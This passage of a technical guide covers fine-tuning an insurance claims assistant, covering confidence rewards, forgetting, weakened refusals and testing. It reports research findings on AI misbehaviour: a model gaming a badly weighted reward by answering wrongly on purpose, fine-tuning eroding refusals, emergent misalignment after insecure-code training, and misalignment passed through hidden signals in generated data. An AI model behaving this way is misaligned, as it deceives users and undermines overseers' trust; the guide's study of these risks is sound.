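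The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, rather than among all questions. Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, while another answers 60 correctly and guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest. The first gives about 18 wrong answers and the second about 2. If each wrong answer cancels out a right one, the second model scores higher, 58 to 52.

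Artificial Analysis uses a net score of this kind. Claude Fable 5.2 has both the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, Fable got about 12% wrong, which is more than half of the questions it didn't answer correctly. It leads because of its higher accuracy, even though it apparently still guesses a lot.

These figures don't show which part of each developer's training caused the differences. The questions also test memory, while a claims assistant should have access to the policy text. But nearly all current models go through reinforcement learning, and their guessing rates range from 4% to 59%, so this kind of training doesn't inevitably lead to frequent guessing.

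### What general preference data leaves out

Human preferences could in principle favour admissions of ignorance, but general preference data doesn't seem to do so reliably. In *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024), Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju tested open models before and after training on general-purpose preferences. The models got better at recognising wrong conduct and their toxicity barely changed, but they became less truthful, agreed more often with stereotypes and leaked more private information.

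One likely reason is that the people comparing replies chose the more helpful or less harmful one, usually without checking facts. Reward models may also contribute, since Leng and colleagues (cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues) found that they often score confident replies higher, whether or not the replies are right.

This seems to be partly a fault in the reward, and a developer can choose a different one. If a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I do not know", guessing can only help. Most benchmarks score answers this way, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, so developers who want high scores have had little reason to discourage guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) now gives 5% of the weight in its main index to avoiding hallucination and 10% to factual accuracy.

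### Rewards for admitting doubt

A simple alternative comes from a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Kalai and colleagues, which Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) build on in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. A right answer earns 1, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence the developer wants before the model answers. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average:

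p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. A wrong answer loses 1 point when t is 0.5, as in Artificial Analysis's net score, and 9 points when t is 0.9.

Another approach bases the reward partly on the model's stated confidence, c. A right answer earns 1 − k(1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −kc². The squared terms come from the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between confidence and outcome. The model maximises its average reward by stating its true chance of being right, p, which gives an average of p − k × p(1 − p).

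Setting the weight k too high can encourage deliberately wrong answers. When k is 1, the average reward is p², so the model always gains by becoming more accurate. When k is 2, the average reward is p(2p − 1), which is negative if p is below 0.5. A model with a 30% chance of being right would then lose 0.12 on average by trying, but would earn 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence.

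Tan and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives the share of correct answers on questions about supplied documents, some of which the researchers had removed.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers and confidence, k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers and confidence, k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
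| Confidence only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last model was probably the most honest and the least useful, since it learned to give wrong answers and report no confidence in them. With k at 2, the model was most likely to give up on hard questions, sometimes just writing "Unknown". On a set of difficult mathematics problems, it gave up on nearly everything, including easy ones that the model trained only for right answers solved 53% of the time. It may have had too little chance of success early in training to learn to do better.

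Sound rewards, such as the one with k = 1, kept accuracy close to that of ordinary training in most of the tests and generally reduced overconfidence. The tests used small models and questions with a single right answer. Scoring a letter, which can be partly right, would need a more complicated reward.

Ma and colleagues are more pessimistic about combining accuracy and confidence in one reward. On one competition test, adding the Brier term with k = 1 lowered accuracy from 40.0% to 32.8%. Across their five mathematics tests, though, accuracy was 56.5%, only slightly below the 57.4% of an ordinary GRPO model that also stated its confidence.

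The paper's own method gives separate rewards to separate parts of the reply. The reward for a right answer affects only the tokens of the reasoning and answer, while the reward for confidence affects only the tokens that state it. GRPO already produces several attempts at each problem, so if six of eight are right, the method can steer stated confidence towards 75%, with some adjustment for whether that attempt succeeded. A model trained this way reached 60.8% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 0.372 for stated confidence under ordinary GRPO.

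### Credit for "I do not know"

The insurer's grader should score a referral to an adjuster above a wrong settlement and below a right one. The comparisons the insurer collects should use the same ranking. In some pairs, adjusters should choose an honest referral over a confident letter with the wrong decision. The insurer also needs pairs in which they choose a correct letter over a needless referral, or the assistant will learn to refer everything.

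The assistant also needs to say what it doesn't know. If the file for the stained ceiling has no plumber's report, the assistant should ask for one. If the report is there but the cause is still unclear, an adjuster should decide.

The assistant should settle a claim only when the expected cost of a wrong settlement is less than the cost of referring the claim to an adjuster. Suppose a wrong settlement costs £1,000, as before, and an adjuster spends half an hour on a referred claim, which costs £20. If p is the assistant's chance of being right, settling is cheaper when (1 − p) × £1,000 is less than £20, so the assistant should settle only when p is more than 98%.

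Training directly on that threshold would probably be a mistake. The penalty for a wrong answer would be 0.98/0.02 = 49 points, so an assistant that was right 90% of the time would lose 4 points on average for each answer it gave. It would learn to refer almost everything and get little practice at deciding. It would be safer to train with a milder reward for accurate confidence and let the insurer's software apply the threshold, which the insurer could then change without retraining.

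This works only if the model's confidence varies enough. Xie and colleagues tested a similar rule on trivia questions, having the model look up documents whenever its confidence was below a threshold. Before instruction tuning, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup from 25% to only 31%, because the model's confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1. After tuning, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. With a threshold of 0.7, the tuned model got 95% of the possible gain in accuracy while looking up documents for 58% of the questions.

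The insurer should set its threshold using closed claims that it hasn't trained on. It can group them by the assistant's confidence and count the errors in each group. With 1,000 such claims, the results might look like this, assuming that adjusters make no mistakes:

| Assistant's confidence | Claims | Wrong | Cost if the assistant settles | Cost if an adjuster does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 99% | 600 | 6 | £6,000 | £12,000 |
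| 95–99% | 250 | 10 | £10,000 | £5,000 |
| Below 95% | 150 | 30 | £30,000 | £3,000 |

The insurer pays least, £14,000 in total, if it lets the assistant settle the first group and refers the other two. If further training made the assistant report over 99% confidence on every claim, with the same 46 errors, the insurer could no longer tell the groups apart. Letting the assistant settle every claim would cost £46,000 and referring all 1,000 would cost £20,000, so the insurer would refer them all and the assistant would save it nothing. The insurer should therefore repeat this count after every round of training and whenever it starts to receive a new kind of claim.

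## What narrow training damages outside its task

The insurer can measure how well its assistant decides claims by counting wrong settlements, but the assistant also needs abilities that the training didn't cover. It has to add up repair bills, follow instructions it hasn't seen before, and respond sensibly when a customer asks which cleaning products to mix for a blocked drain. Training on claim letters can weaken all of these abilities. Some of the damage is forgetting, as in the early case of InstructGPT's alignment tax, and some is less safe behaviour.

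### Why learning one task disturbs another

A language model uses the same weights to write claims letters, do arithmetic and refuse dangerous requests. Training it on the letters changes whichever weights lower the loss on them, regardless of what else those weights do.

A simple approximation shows how the damage grows. Suppose the original model is already about as good at arithmetic as its weights allow, so a very small change in any direction hardly matters. If training then moves the weights a distance d, the loss on arithmetic rises by roughly:

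extra loss ≈ ½ × h × d²

Here h is how sensitive the model's arithmetic is to changes in that direction. The damage grows with the square of the distance, so the last 30% of the distance causes about half of it. The gain on claim letters usually levels off as the model learns them, so the end of a training run can improve the letters only slightly while causing most of the damage. The damage also depends on the direction of the change, because h may be close to zero for some changes and large for others.

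### Large losses in specialist models

Some of the largest recent losses come from the MemSFT experiments by Wang and colleagues. They trained Qwen3 models on 500,000 biology examples, 30,000 geoscience examples or 55,000 legal ones, then gave them five general tests. The table shows the 14-billion-parameter model's results after training in two of these fields.

| Version | Specialist test | Mathematics | Following instructions | Average of five general tests |
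|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.6 (biology), 49.8 (law) | 96.4 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Biology, all weights trained | 41.2 | 31.2 | 18.9 | 51.8 |
| Biology, LoRA | 32.1 | 96.0 | 44.0 | 73.6 |
| Law, all weights trained | 55.0 | 67.5 | 70.1 | 73.0 |
| Law, LoRA | 56.5 | 51.8 | 70.5 | 69.7 |

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the collapse after biology training to the data, which consists largely of DNA, RNA and protein sequences. Law is much closer to claims handling. Training on legal data raised legal scores by 5 to 7 points but lowered scores elsewhere by 10 to 14. LoRA lowered them more than full training did, even though it made one pass through the data instead of three. Training also damaged some performance within law. On a task that involves calculating sums of money in criminal cases, the original model scored 95.6, the fully trained one 62.8 and the LoRA one 74.6. An insurer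 could easily miss a loss like that if it looked only at the average legal score, which rose.

The RAFT experiments by Li and colleagues used far less data, about 2,000 pairs per field, and also showed losses. After ordinary instruction tuning, average scores over five fields on a set of open-ended questions fell from 68.0 to 61.5 for SmolLM3, from 46.0 to 36.8 for a small Llama model and from 52.5 to 31.5 for Phi-4-mini. The worst score was 17.0, for Phi-4-mini after training on law and government. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, hardly changed.

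### Similar gains with little forgetting

Results like these have given instruction tuning a reputation for severe forgetting. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that much of this forgetting comes from how researchers choose their training settings. They repeated experiments from two earlier papers and changed only the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples in each training step). All runs made two passes through the data.

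| Model and new task | Learning rate | Batch size | Gain on new task | Change in other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, using software tools | 0.00005 | 64 | +26.1 | −10.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, using software tools | 0.00001 | 16 | +25.1 | −1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 0.00005 | 128 | +9.3 | −33.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 0.00001 | 16 | +12.1 | +0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, following instructions | 0.00005 | 128 | +22.6 | −25.9 |
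| Llama-3.1-8B, following instructions | 0.000005 | 32 | +18.2 | −1.6 |

Anyone who chose between the first two versions by their score on the new task would pick the first, gaining one point there but losing about nine elsewhere.

Gentler settings worked less well on some tasks. When Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from the American bar exam, the version with the best overall balance gained 23.3 points but lost an average of 9.9 across nine other abilities, including about 19 in mathematics and 23 in following instructions. When they limited the average loss to 3 points, the gain fell to 7.3.

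An average can also hide a loss that matters. The best version trained on chemistry lost only 1.4 points on average, but its score for following instructions fell by 9 points while its coding score rose by 6. The claims assistant never writes code and has to obey every new rule the insurer puts in its prompt, so a gain in coding would not make up for a loss in following instructions.

### Learning rate, data or measurement

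The learning rate and batch size explain most of the forgetting in the experiments that Joshi and colleagues repeated, since the researchers changed nothing else. But Li and colleagues trained at 0.000005, the lowest rate that Joshi and colleagues tried, and their models still got much worse at open-ended questions. It is unclear whether these settings explain the forgetting in MemSFT, because Wang and colleagues used a single LoRA learning rate of 0.0003 for every model and field, without looking for one that preserved general abilities. That rate isn't directly comparable with the others because LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full training, and Joshi and colleagues didn't test LoRA.

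Some of the disagreement comes from how the damage was measured. At the highest learning rate, Joshi and colleagues' models lost 20–49 points on tests that require a written reply, but only 3–8 points on multiple-choice tests. The RAFT models showed the same split between open-ended questions and MMLU, which is multiple choice. Other AI models graded RAFT's open-ended answers, so part of that drop may be a change of style that the graders scored lower, though customers would still see the change.

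The damage also depends on the training data. Full training on biology data lowered Qwen3-14B's general ability by 31 points, compared with 25 for geoscience and 10 for law, as one might expect from how strange the data looks. With LoRA, however, law did the most damage.

Badly chosen settings therefore seem to cause many of the catastrophic losses, though a smaller loss in written replies can remain even with gentle settings. The insurer should try several learning rates and test each version on written tasks outside claims. Joshi and colleagues describe a way to do this that took four runs per task instead of 21 and found the best version on two of their three tasks. It starts with the smallest batch size and a middling learning rate, then moves to a lower rate if other abilities have fallen by more than 2 points and to a higher one if they haven't. Using only three of the nine tests, which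 covered general knowledge, mathematics and harmful requests, led to the same choices.

The insurer can't replace those tests by monitoring the training run, because neither the loss on the new task nor the distance the weights moved distinguished runs with catastrophic forgetting from runs without it. This suggests that the direction of the change, the h in the formula above, matters at least as much as its size.

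### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Unlike instruction tuning, methods such as GRPO are on-policy, meaning that the model trains on replies it has just written. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared GRPO with instruction tuning by training dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, chemistry and tool use. For GRPO, they rewarded only right answers and used no KL penalty. As the models improved at the new task, those trained with GRPO kept their other abilities almost unchanged, while the instruction-tuned models lost other abilities, most sharply in mathematics.

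Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by the number of ways to solve a task. Suppose the original assistant correctly declines slow-leak claims in its own words 40% of the time and in the adjusters' words 10% of the time, and wrongly pays the rest. A grader that checks only the decision rewards both kinds of refusal equally. Reinforcement learning would ideally double both, to 80% and 20%. Instruction tuning on the adjusters' letters pushes the adjusters' wording towards 100%. Both models now always make the right decision, but they have moved different distances from the original. Measured as in the RLHF penalty, the KL divergences are:

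reinforcement learning: 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.69 nats

instruction tuning: 1 × ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats

If the explanation is right, KL divergence on the new task should predict forgetting, whichever method trained the model. Shenfeld and colleagues first tested this by training a small network to sort handwritten digits into odd and even and measuring how much it forgot about pictures of clothing. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both methods in this network, and 71% in the language models.

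The researchers also ran a more direct test. In the digit task, any even digit counts as a correct label for an even image, so many sets of labels are equally right. They calculated which set was closest to the original network's outputs and used it for ordinary supervised training. The resulting network forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on data from a model trained with reinforcement learning also matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting. Both results suggest that forgetting depends on which outputs the model learns, and that reinforcement learning reduces it because it happens to favour outputs close to the original model's.

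The low-forgetting runs by Joshi and colleagues fit this account in one respect, because they show that a model can retain its abilities while training on other people's answers. It is unclear whether those runs also had low KL divergence, which wasn't among the warning signs the team tracked. Reinforcement learning kept some advantage in their smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, even after they tuned the settings. GRPO gained 8.7 points on general knowledge and lost 0.1 elsewhere, while instruction tuning gained 6.2 and lost 2.7.

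The strongest evidence comes from a tiny image classifier, and nobody can calculate the closest correct set of claim letters as was done for the classifier's outputs. The insurer can get nearer to that set by training on correct letters that the assistant wrote itself, as in the earlier advice on calibration. Staying close to the original model has a drawback, though. In the example above, reinforcement learning would leave the assistant using its own words 80% of the time, when the insurer may have wanted the adjusters' words.

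### Harmless data and weaker refusals

In 2023 Qi and colleagues found that tuning a safety-trained model on harmless data could make it more likely to comply with harmful requests. The data included Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used sets of ordinary instructions, as Gan, Li and Luo (2026) recount in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*. Later research they cite suggests this happens because safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. A model usually signals a refusal in its opening words, so training it to open every reply with a decision on a claim could plausibly interfere with refusals. The damage isn't inevitable, since Gan and colleagues found weakened safety in specialist models for code and mathematics but not in a medical one.

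Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, measured the effect in three fields. He trained three small models with LoRA on public data from healthcare, law and finance, repeating each run with three random starting points. He then sent each model 200 harmful requests and tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. These are the averages for the two models that had refused most harmful requests to begin with:

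| Model and measure | Before | After healthcare | After law | After finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, harmful requests not refused | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, harmful requests not refused | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |
| Gemma-2 2B, TruthfulQA score | 53.1% | 46.2% | 52.3% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, TruthfulQA score | 43.4% | 40.8% | 45.6% | 45.6% |

Refusals weakened in every case, usually by a few points. Truthfulness fell for one model and rose for the other after the same finance training, so the insurer can't predict its own result from results on somebody else's model. The third model, TinyLlama, had refused nothing before training.

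The count depends on a program that looks for phrases such as "I cannot" near the start of a reply. The table gives Llama's rate after legal training as 10.2%, which corrects the 70% reported in the first version of the paper. The program had missed refusals in which Llama wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe, because it recognised only straight ones.

Joshi and colleagues also tested how models respond to harmful prompts. Qwen2.5-7B originally scored 77.2 on this test. The best-balanced chemistry version scored 75.1, and the bar exam version, trained at a higher learning rate, scored 65.2. More aggressive training therefore seems to weaken refusals along with other abilities.

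### Emergent misalignment

When a model has only lost some refusals, someone still has to make a harmful request to get a harmful answer. Emergent misalignment is stranger because the model gives harmful answers to innocent questions unrelated to its training.

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) is the main study. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had a security flaw the reply didn't mention. As expected, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming requests. But when the researchers asked it about other subjects, such as its philosophical views, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. These included violent or illegal advice and the claim that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o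 gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

The rate was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1, and close to zero for some weaker models. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. They selected the questions to reveal misalignment, so 20% isn't the share of ordinary conversations that would go wrong.

Control experiments narrowed down the cause. A model trained on secure code stayed aligned, which rules out programming data alone. So did a model trained on the same insecure replies when the user had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model picks up the intent behind the replies. A malicious assistant would secretly give flawed code to a user who trusts it, and would also answer other questions badly. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026),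 a press release on the study, reports a more cautious version of their suggestion, that training a model to behave badly in one task reinforces that kind of behaviour in others.

Another theory was that ordinary post-training causes the problem by giving models a detailed idea of good and bad conduct. Betley and colleagues tested this by training a base model on the insecure code, and it also became misaligned. But it answered everything with code, so they had to put their questions inside a programming task, where it is hard to tell a misaligned answer from an insecure one.

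They also found more misaligned answers when the test questions resembled the training data in format. Asking the model to format its answer as a Python program raised the rate, even in models that had seemed fine when questioned normally. An insurer that tests its assistant with casual questions could miss bad conduct that appears when the same questions are laid out like a claim file.

### Claim letters with some bad advice

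Every reply in the insecure-code data was bad, but an insurer's archive would hold mostly good letters and some wrong ones. The insurer most needs to know how misalignment grows with the share of bad letters, which the experiments by Betley and colleagues don't measure.

Paramkusham provides some indirect evidence. He also trained each model on a version of the data in which a program had altered about 60% of the examples. Most alterations added something misleading to the request but kept the right answer, though some of the finance examples ended up with wrong answers. Compared with training on clean data, this changed truthfulness by at most 1 point and refusals by at most 5 points, in no consistent direction. That is mildly reassuring, but the models were small and he didn't ask the kind of questions that reveal emergent misalignment.

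If apparent intent causes the damage, scattered mistakes should be much less dangerous than uniform ones. Suppose a careful adjuster gets 10% of letters wrong, while one who wants to cheat customers gets 90% wrong. The careful adjuster is then 9⁸, or about 43 million, times more likely to produce a particular set of ten letters with one error. Training a neural network isn't literally this kind of inference, but data like this should do little to make the model imitate a cheat.

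Bad letters that form a pattern are more worrying. Suppose every letter about a slow leak falsely tells the customer that there is no right of appeal. Like the insecure code, those letters quietly harm someone who asked for help. Betley and colleagues cite other researchers who produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice and risky financial advice. They found it at rates of up to 40%, and in open-weight models with as few as half a billion parameters. Training on wrong answers written by people caused it too, although those models also tended to become incoherent.

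Stopping the training early probably wouldn't solve the problem. Betley and colleagues tested Qwen every ten steps and found that models trained on insecure code began to diverge from those trained on secure code after about 40 steps, while they were still improving at their task. The control experiment with requested code suggests a better precaution. If the insurer wants to train on bad letters, for example to teach the assistant to spot errors, the request should say that the letter is an example of a mistake. Otherwise the insurer should remove the bad letters, starting with any that mislead customers in the same way each time.

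Reading the training data may not be enough to catch problems if another model wrote it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a version of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned after training on insecure code wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed every sequence that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666, but training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned. The insurer should therefore test a model's conduct before using it to write or rephrase training letters.

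### Remedies and their measured effects

Researchers have tested several ways to reduce forgetting. In each pair of figures below, the first is from ordinary tuning and the second is from tuning with the remedy. The rows use different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the remedies.

| Remedy | Model and task | Score on the task | Points lost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate, smaller batches | Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 69.4 → 72.2 | 33.0 → 0 |
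| One general example for each specialist one | Qwen3-14B with LoRA, biology | 32.1 → 34.5 | 9.6 → 4.7 |
| LoRA change scaled to 60% | Qwen3-14B with LoRA, biology | 32.1 → 27.4 | 9.6 → 1.1 |
| Self-distillation | Qwen2.5-7B, bar exam | 73.0 → 76.5 | 9.9 → 5.4 |
| Rewritten answers and distillation from the original | Phi-4-mini, five fields | 17.1 → 21.6 | 21.0 → 9.3 |
| Original and tuned models share the writing | Gemma3-4B, mathematics | 53.3 → 56.1 | 6.8 → 0 |

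A lower learning rate is the obvious first thing to try, because it requires only a few extra runs. Scaling the LoRA change takes even less work, because it needs no further training. The insurer multiplies the product of the added matrices by a number below one, so that the model uses W + 0.6 × B × A. In the biology experiment, scaling by 0.6 kept 82% of the gain and removed almost 90% of the loss. Scaling by 0.8 kept nearly all of the gain but left more than half of the loss.

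Mixing in general examples, often called replay, halved the average loss and slightly improved the biology score. But it doubled the training data and lowered the mathematics score from 96.0 to 91.3, so the general examples may need to cover each ability the insurer wants to keep.

In distillation, the model being trained writes a reply, and a second model gives probabilities for each next token. Training moves the first model's probabilities towards the second's. The second model can also be given the expert's answer, so that it moves the first towards that answer while preserving the original model's way of writing. Li and colleagues used the original model as the second model, while self-distillation uses a slowly updated copy of the model being trained. Joshi and colleagues found that self-distillation worked across a wider range of learning rates than instruction tuning, though high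 rates could still cause severe forgetting. On chemistry and tool use, instruction tuning with well-chosen settings did about as well as self-distillation, which takes nearly twice as much computation to train.

The method in the last row avoids the problem by keeping both models. In *CPR for LLMs*, Ki, Nam and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, called a router, that selects the original model, the tuned one or a blend of both to generate each token. They trained it on tokens that the original model got wrong and the tuned one got right. Across two models and two fields, the router cut the loss of general ability from 3.4–14.5% to at most 0.5%, and used the tuned model for about a third of tokens. The insurer would have to keep two models in memory, which partly defeats the purpose of choosing a small one.

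These remedies address lost abilities. Adding safety training has had less consistent results. Paramkusham tried three ways of adding it, all using Anthropic's public set of conversations for training models to be helpful and harmless. DPO after the specialist training made no difference, and its loss hardly moved from its starting value of 0.69. Adding a separately trained safety adapter barely affected refusals but lowered Gemma's truthfulness by another 4 points.

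Mixing safety conversations into the specialist data made things worse. In the two safety-trained models, the share of harmful requests they didn't refuse rose by almost 10 points on average, and by 45 points in the worst case. Those runs also used more specialist data in law and finance, which may have added to the damage. But the conversations were probably part of the problem, because most of their preferred replies were helpful answers rather than refusals. When Paramkusham trained Gemma on such replies alone, the share of harmful requests it didn't refuse rose from 1.5% to 24.5%. If the insurer adds safety examples to its claim letters, it should choose ones in which the assistant refuses something harmful, and mix in enough ordinary questions about blocked drains that the model doesn't start refusing those too.

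## Testing whether the tuned model is fit for use

Adding safety data can make a model less safe, so careful training doesn't guarantee that the claims assistant will be sound. The insurer has to test the finished model, and it should decide most of the details of how to test it before training begins.

### Pass marks and baselines

The insurer should write down the pass marks before training, along with what happens if the assistant misses one, because people who have spent months on a model can usually find a reason to excuse a bad result. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) suggests that organisations set minimum thresholds an AI agent must meet before it leaves its pilot, much as aircraft systems need certification, with stricter requirements for agents that work unsupervised. An assistant that gets 90% of its letters right may help an adjuster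 who checks every one, but it would harm customers if its letters went straight to them.

Human performance is a reasonable guide for setting pass marks. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested four claims experts on a sample of its 3,780 synthetic insurance claims. The experts matched the reference answer on whether to pay in 97% of cases and on the amount in 96%. Six general models got 74–80% of the decisions right on the full set, and 48–73% when the amount also had to be right. This gap probably exaggerates the models' weakness, because the experts could consult the individual rules and the models made their final decisions without them.

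The insurer should compare the tuned model with at least two others. Its untuned parent shows what the training changed, and the best current general assistant shows whether the training was worth paying for. Both should get the insurer's best prompt and the same documents as the tuned model. Suppose the parent gets 78% of difficult claims right, the general assistant 86% and the tuned model 87%. The training then raised accuracy by nine percentage points, but the insurer could have achieved nearly the same accuracy by using the general assistant with a good prompt.

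### What to test

The main test should use recently closed claims that nobody has used to train the model, write the prompt or choose between saved versions. Two adjusters should confirm each answer, because even published tests contain mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench, the customer service benchmark, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

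A random sample will contain few unusual claims, so the insurer needs a second test set for these, scored separately. It could include claims for subsidence, claims under a policy launched last month, and claims from customers who write in incomplete sentences.

Changing one fact in a file is a good way to test whether the assistant reads it. The insurer can copy the stained-ceiling claim and alter only the plumber's report, from a slow leak to a burst pipe. The decision should then change, but not if only the customer's name is altered. *InsClaimBench* contains 3,405 such pairs of original and altered claims. When a changed fact should have reversed an intermediate judgment, such as what caused the loss, the models missed 29–40% of the changes even though they had judged the original claim correctly. All six models were weakest at judging the event and its cause, the step that distinguishes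 a burst pipe from a slow leak, and got 70–76% right.

The insurer should also grade the model's reasons for each decision. Depending on the model, 48–67% of all claims in the benchmark had the right final decision but at least one mistake about an individual rule.

Rules that the assistant must never break need a separate pass mark, since a good average can hide a rare but serious failure. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason. Even a perfect test score doesn't show that the assistant will never break a rule. An assistant that broke the £5,000 rule 1% of the time would still pass 300 tests in a row about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049. So, at about 95% confidence, 300 tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1%, and 3,000 rule out rates above about 0.1%. If the insurer gets 10,000 claims a year above £5,000,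 a 0.1% failure rate would still mean ten unauthorised payments, so the block in the payment system should stay.

The last set tests abilities outside claims handling, such as doing arithmetic, following unfamiliar instructions, and refusing harmful requests. The insurer should compare the results with the parent model's. It should also format some of the questions like a claim file, because emergent misalignment may be easier to find in that format.

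### How many claims the test needs

Suppose the general assistant gets 79% of difficult claims right and the insurer hopes the tuned model will reach 87%. If each model gets its own random set of claims, the number needed for each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the models are equally good. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of this size. With p₁ = 0.79 and p₂ = 0.87, n is 7.84 × 0.279 / 0.0064, or about 340 claims for each model and 680 in total. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends doing a calculation like this before comparing language models.

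Giving both models the same claims is more efficient. Some claims are hard for any model, and when each model gets a different set, one may do worse simply because it drew more of the hard ones. With shared claims, this source of error largely cancels. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) expresses this as a variance:

variance of difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance

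The covariance is large when the models tend to succeed and fail on the same claims. For right-or-wrong answers, the number of claims needed depends on how often only one model is right:

| Only the tuned model right | Only the general assistant right | Shared claims needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0% | 90 |
| 12% | 4% | 190 |
| 15% | 7% | 260 |
| 18.3% | 10.3% | 340 |

The last row assumes that the two models succeed or fail independently of each other. Even then, the insurer needs 340 claims in total instead of 680. It won't know the disagreement rate in advance, so 340 is a safe number to collect.

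The standard analysis is McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains for language models. The test uses only the claims where the models disagree. If only the tuned model is right on 23 claims and only the general assistant is right on 8, equally accurate models would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1% of the time.

These calculations can go wrong in ways that are easy to miss. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) shows that a common shortcut with standard calculators gives half the number of shared tasks the test needs. Another mistake is to count four rewordings of one claim as four independent claims. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study of changes in model behaviour, avoids this by treating each question and its rewordings as a single unit. It also cites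 a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40–60% too small. If the true error is twice the reported one, an 8-point gain that looks convincing could easily be due to chance.

Showing that the tuned model has lost no ability takes more data than showing a large gain. If the tuned model and its parent disagree on 10% of arithmetic questions, a test of 100 questions measures the difference in their accuracy to within about 6 percentage points either way. Narrowing this to 2 points takes about 960 questions, which is practical because a program can mark arithmetic.

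### Being right every time

A model that has an 87% chance of getting a claim right on each try will get it right five times in a row only about half the time (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.498), assuming the tries are independent and every claim is equally hard. At the other extreme, a model could get the same 87% of claims right on every try and always fail on the rest, so it would get 87% of claims right five times in a row. The second model is much easier to manage, because the insurer can find out which claims it fails on and send them to adjusters.

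Real models fall in between. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The questions came in groups of four, an original and three close variants. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when a model had to answer all four versions correctly on four tries each. If each try independently had a 97% chance of success, all sixteen would succeed only 61% of the time, so the failures must be concentrated in certain questions.

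Gemini 3.8 Flash was right on 87.1% of single tries, which matches the 87% example. It got 81.7% of questions right on all four tries, compared with the 58% expected if its tries were independent. But failing one question only weakly predicted failure on its close variants. The insurer will therefore learn more from a few rewordings of each claim than from many repeats of the same wording.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already failed, so failure rates on ordinary questions should be lower. Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers, which matters if the assistant will look at photographs of ceilings. Claude Sonnet 5.5's sixteen-try score rose from 35% at low reasoning effort to 68% at maximum, so the insurer should test each model at the setting it intends to pay for.

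Rabanser and colleagues measured the reliability of agents, which use tools and take several steps. They ran 15 models five times on each task, reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some tool calls fail. Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy. Most models handled failed tool calls well, but many were still sensitive to harmless rewording. The newest models in the study, including GPT-5.5, already have successors. GPT-6.2 Astra was almost perfectly consistent when Kelly and colleagues repeated a question, although their questions didn't involve tools.

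A sensible test for the claims assistant is to run 100 claims five times each, with different wording every time. Claims with mixed results are good candidates for referral.

### Why the training grader can't give the final mark

By the end of training, the model may have learned to make many of the mistakes that the grader misses, and the same grader will miss them again in the final test.

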